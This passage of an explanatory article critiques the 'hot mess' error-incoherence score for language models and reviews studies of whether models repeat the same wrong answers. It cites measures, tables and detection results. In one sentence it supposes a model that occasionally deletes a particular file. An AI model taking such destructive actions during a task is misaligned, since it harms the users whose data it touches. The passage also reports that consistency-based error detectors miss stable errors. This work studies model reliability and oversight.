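Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the re-analysis, but Sohl-Dickstein had earlier answered a similar objection from RobertM, who described a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Such a model makes almost no errors but counts as highly incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the score measures only variance's relative contribution to error, not how many errors a model makes, and that such a model would be safer because its errors would not be consistent. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the authors suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

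This defence works for a single model. If a model usually answers a question correctly, all its errors on that question depart from its usual behaviour, and a score of 1.000 correctly describes them. The defence doesn't work for comparisons between models of different accuracy, because a rising score may mean only that the larger model's usual answer is right on more questions.

The finding about longer reasoning holds up better. On the same questions, the longer and shorter runs had similar accuracy, so the denominator was about the same, and the longer runs must have varied more to have higher error-incoherence. Across questions, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. If the models had changed their answers equally often throughout, this fall would have lowered error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. For the leading models, the main results use probabilities that the models stated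 for each option, so the simplified formula doesn't apply directly. The researchers report the same pattern when those models chose single letters.

Faulty answer keys can instead lower the score. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of a test's questions, and a model answers each question correctly on 80% of runs. Its error-incoherence is about 0.93. If the model improves to 98%, the score falls to about 0.51, because correct answers marked wrong now make up half of its recorded errors and the model repeats them almost every time. With a perfect key, both scores would be 1. Hägele and colleagues assume that no labels are wrong, so faulty keys could explain part of the fall on easy questions, where larger models make few real errors.

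### Four other measures of the same answers

Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the same data. The last two columns below show each measure's value for the two models in the invented example.

| Measure | What it shows | Uses the answer key | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | How widely the answers are spread, in units called nats | No | 0.50 | 0.33 |
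| Self-disagreement | How often two runs give different answers | No | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Flip rate | How often a run differs from the modal answer | No | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lapse rate | How often the model misses a question it usually gets right | Yes | 0.20 | 0.10 |

All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. This was true on the hardest fifth of MMLU, where error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. It was also true on the full GPQA set and on its hardest fifth.

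The two sets of results are compatible. If self-disagreement falls as models grow but the error rate falls faster, the ratio of self-disagreement to error rises. Larger models would then change their answers less often, but a larger share of their remaining errors would come from such changes.

A measure can depend on accuracy even if it ignores the answer key. The flip rate is 1 minus the ceiling, so it can't be higher than the model's error rate. Suppose a model has the same chance of being right on every question, and that chance rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Its flip rate and lapse rate both fall from 0.4 to 0.1, even if it chooses among the wrong options as randomly as before. Entropy and self-disagreement fall too. All four measures, like outcome consistency, depend on accuracy, so their decline with size may only reflect the larger models' higher accuracy.

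Comparing models of equal accuracy would settle this. In Ding's 48-question comparison of one such pair, the flip rate was 0.11 for GPT-4.1 and 0.18 for GPT-4.1 mini. This suggests that the larger model's answers really were more stable, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

### Knowing what the error will be without knowing when

Neither error-incoherence nor the four alternatives measure whether a model's wrong answers are the same each time. Suppose the model that is right on eight runs out of nine always answers B when it is wrong. As with the photograph model's "yellow" bananas, it is easy to predict what the error will be, but not when it will happen.

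If the wrong answers were instead split evenly between B and C, the ceiling on errors would fall from 1 to 0.5. Error-incoherence, the flip rate and the lapse rate would not change. Entropy would rise from 0.35 to 0.43 nats and self-disagreement from 0.198 to 0.204, but both would also rise if the model made more errors of the same kind.

This weakens the link between error-incoherence and unpredictable failure. Hägele and colleagues compare failures that come mostly from variance to industrial accidents. An accident that happens at random times but always in the same way is much easier to guard against than one that takes a new form each time. If a model occasionally deletes a particular file, for example, an engineer can protect that file without knowing when the next attempt will come. The samples that both groups analysed include the wrong answers, so researchers could use them to calculate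 the ceiling on errors.

### A test without an answer key

Graham and colleagues also designed their own test, which gives a model little good reason to vary its answers. They wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, such as whether someone who has had four beers in two hours can drive home. They put each question 20 times to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. A language model then sorted each set of answers into groups that contradicted one another. The score is the entropy across these groups, which is zero if all 20 answers are compatible.

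The 16 models had an average score of 0.06 nats. A question scores 0.20 if one of its 20 answers contradicts the rest, so a model would average 0.06 if it gave one contradictory answer on about 30% of questions and none on the others. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code scored 0.89. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities.

A model that gave the same dangerous advice on all 20 runs would score zero, so these scores don't measure errors. The questions have sensible answers that capable models nearly always give, so accuracy probably explains part of the low spread. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of questions may favour the leading models, because the expected answers match what developers train models to say. They designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, and they don't claim it proves these models are coherent.

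### How often wrong answers repeat

A few studies record whether a model repeats the same wrong answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models that can read images on following paths, showing each model 300 images three times. Each answer was a sequence of eight colours, so two random wrong answers would almost never match.

| Model | Two wrong runs that gave the same sequence | Implied ceiling on errors |
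|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 41.7% | 0.42–0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.5% | 0.47–0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 0.57–0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 58.3% | 0.58–0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 0.60–0.77 |
| GLM-4.6V | 74.3% | 0.74–0.86 |

The last column is calculated from the m and √m limits and applies to images that a model repeatedly gets wrong. For these models, someone who had seen one wrong answer could often predict the next one exactly, but even the best possible predictor would miss a substantial share of the wrong answers.

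Ding's data allow a comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini at similar accuracy. In about 71% of the cases where GPT-4.1's most common answer to a GPQA question was wrong, the model gave that answer on at least 80% of runs. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figure was just under half. Many of these errors also persisted when the prompt changed. On 28% of questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 got a single wrong answer on most runs, though that answer may have differed between participants. For mini, the figure was 14%. The content of the larger model's errors was therefore easier to predict, and higher accuracy can't explain the difference.

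#### Repeated errors in larger models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, provide the most direct evidence on model size. They asked nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, science and trivia questions without answer options. For every question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers from it. They called the error "self-consistent" if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. This standard is strict, since a wrong answer that appears on 95% of runs would meet it only 46% of the time.

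As the models grew, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly while the number of other errors fell sharply, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. Larger models seem to lose mainly the errors that vary from run to run. Someone who has seen a larger model's earlier answers should therefore find it easier to predict the content of its remaining errors.

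There are two reasons for caution. Right answers marked wrong would produce the same pattern, because a capable model repeats them and further improvement doesn't remove them. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes models favour their most likely answers, so the errors would look less stable at the temperature of 1.0 that Ding used.

Most of these repeated errors seem to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The figure is low partly because the standard is strict and Llama is larger. Even so, it suggests that a model's own record can give a predictor information that other models' answers would not.

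#### Repeated failure with different answers

Some studies of repeated errors measure only whether the model fails again. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, poses each question with two different sets of documents. Models were 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely to get one version wrong if they got the other wrong, depending on the model. The study concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

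The ratios alone don't support such a strong conclusion. If a model errs on 10% of questions, a ratio of 10.7 means it still gets one version right 46% of the time after failing the other. Differences in difficulty between questions can also produce a high ratio. On the earlier test of 500 easy and 500 hard questions, with success rates of 95% and 25%, the ratio would be 3.6 even if the wrong answers were completely random.

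#### Stable answers as a false sign of success

Repetition is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models selected genes from the results of an experiment. Each model gave nearly identical answers on every run, but some of these answers included none of the genes that a standard statistical method selected.

Diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing them in order, also repeat some errors. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran each question 20 times and found some wrong answers that were highly stable within and between runs. These made up 13.4% of the cases in which the most common answer was wrong, and nearly all were identical on all 20 runs.

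Stable errors are hard to detect by checking whether a model's answers agree with each other. Tan and colleagues tested a method that samples several answers and treats wide variation in meaning as a sign of error. It separated right answers from unstable errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For stable errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. The method is therefore worst at flagging the errors whose content is easiest to predict from a model's past answers.
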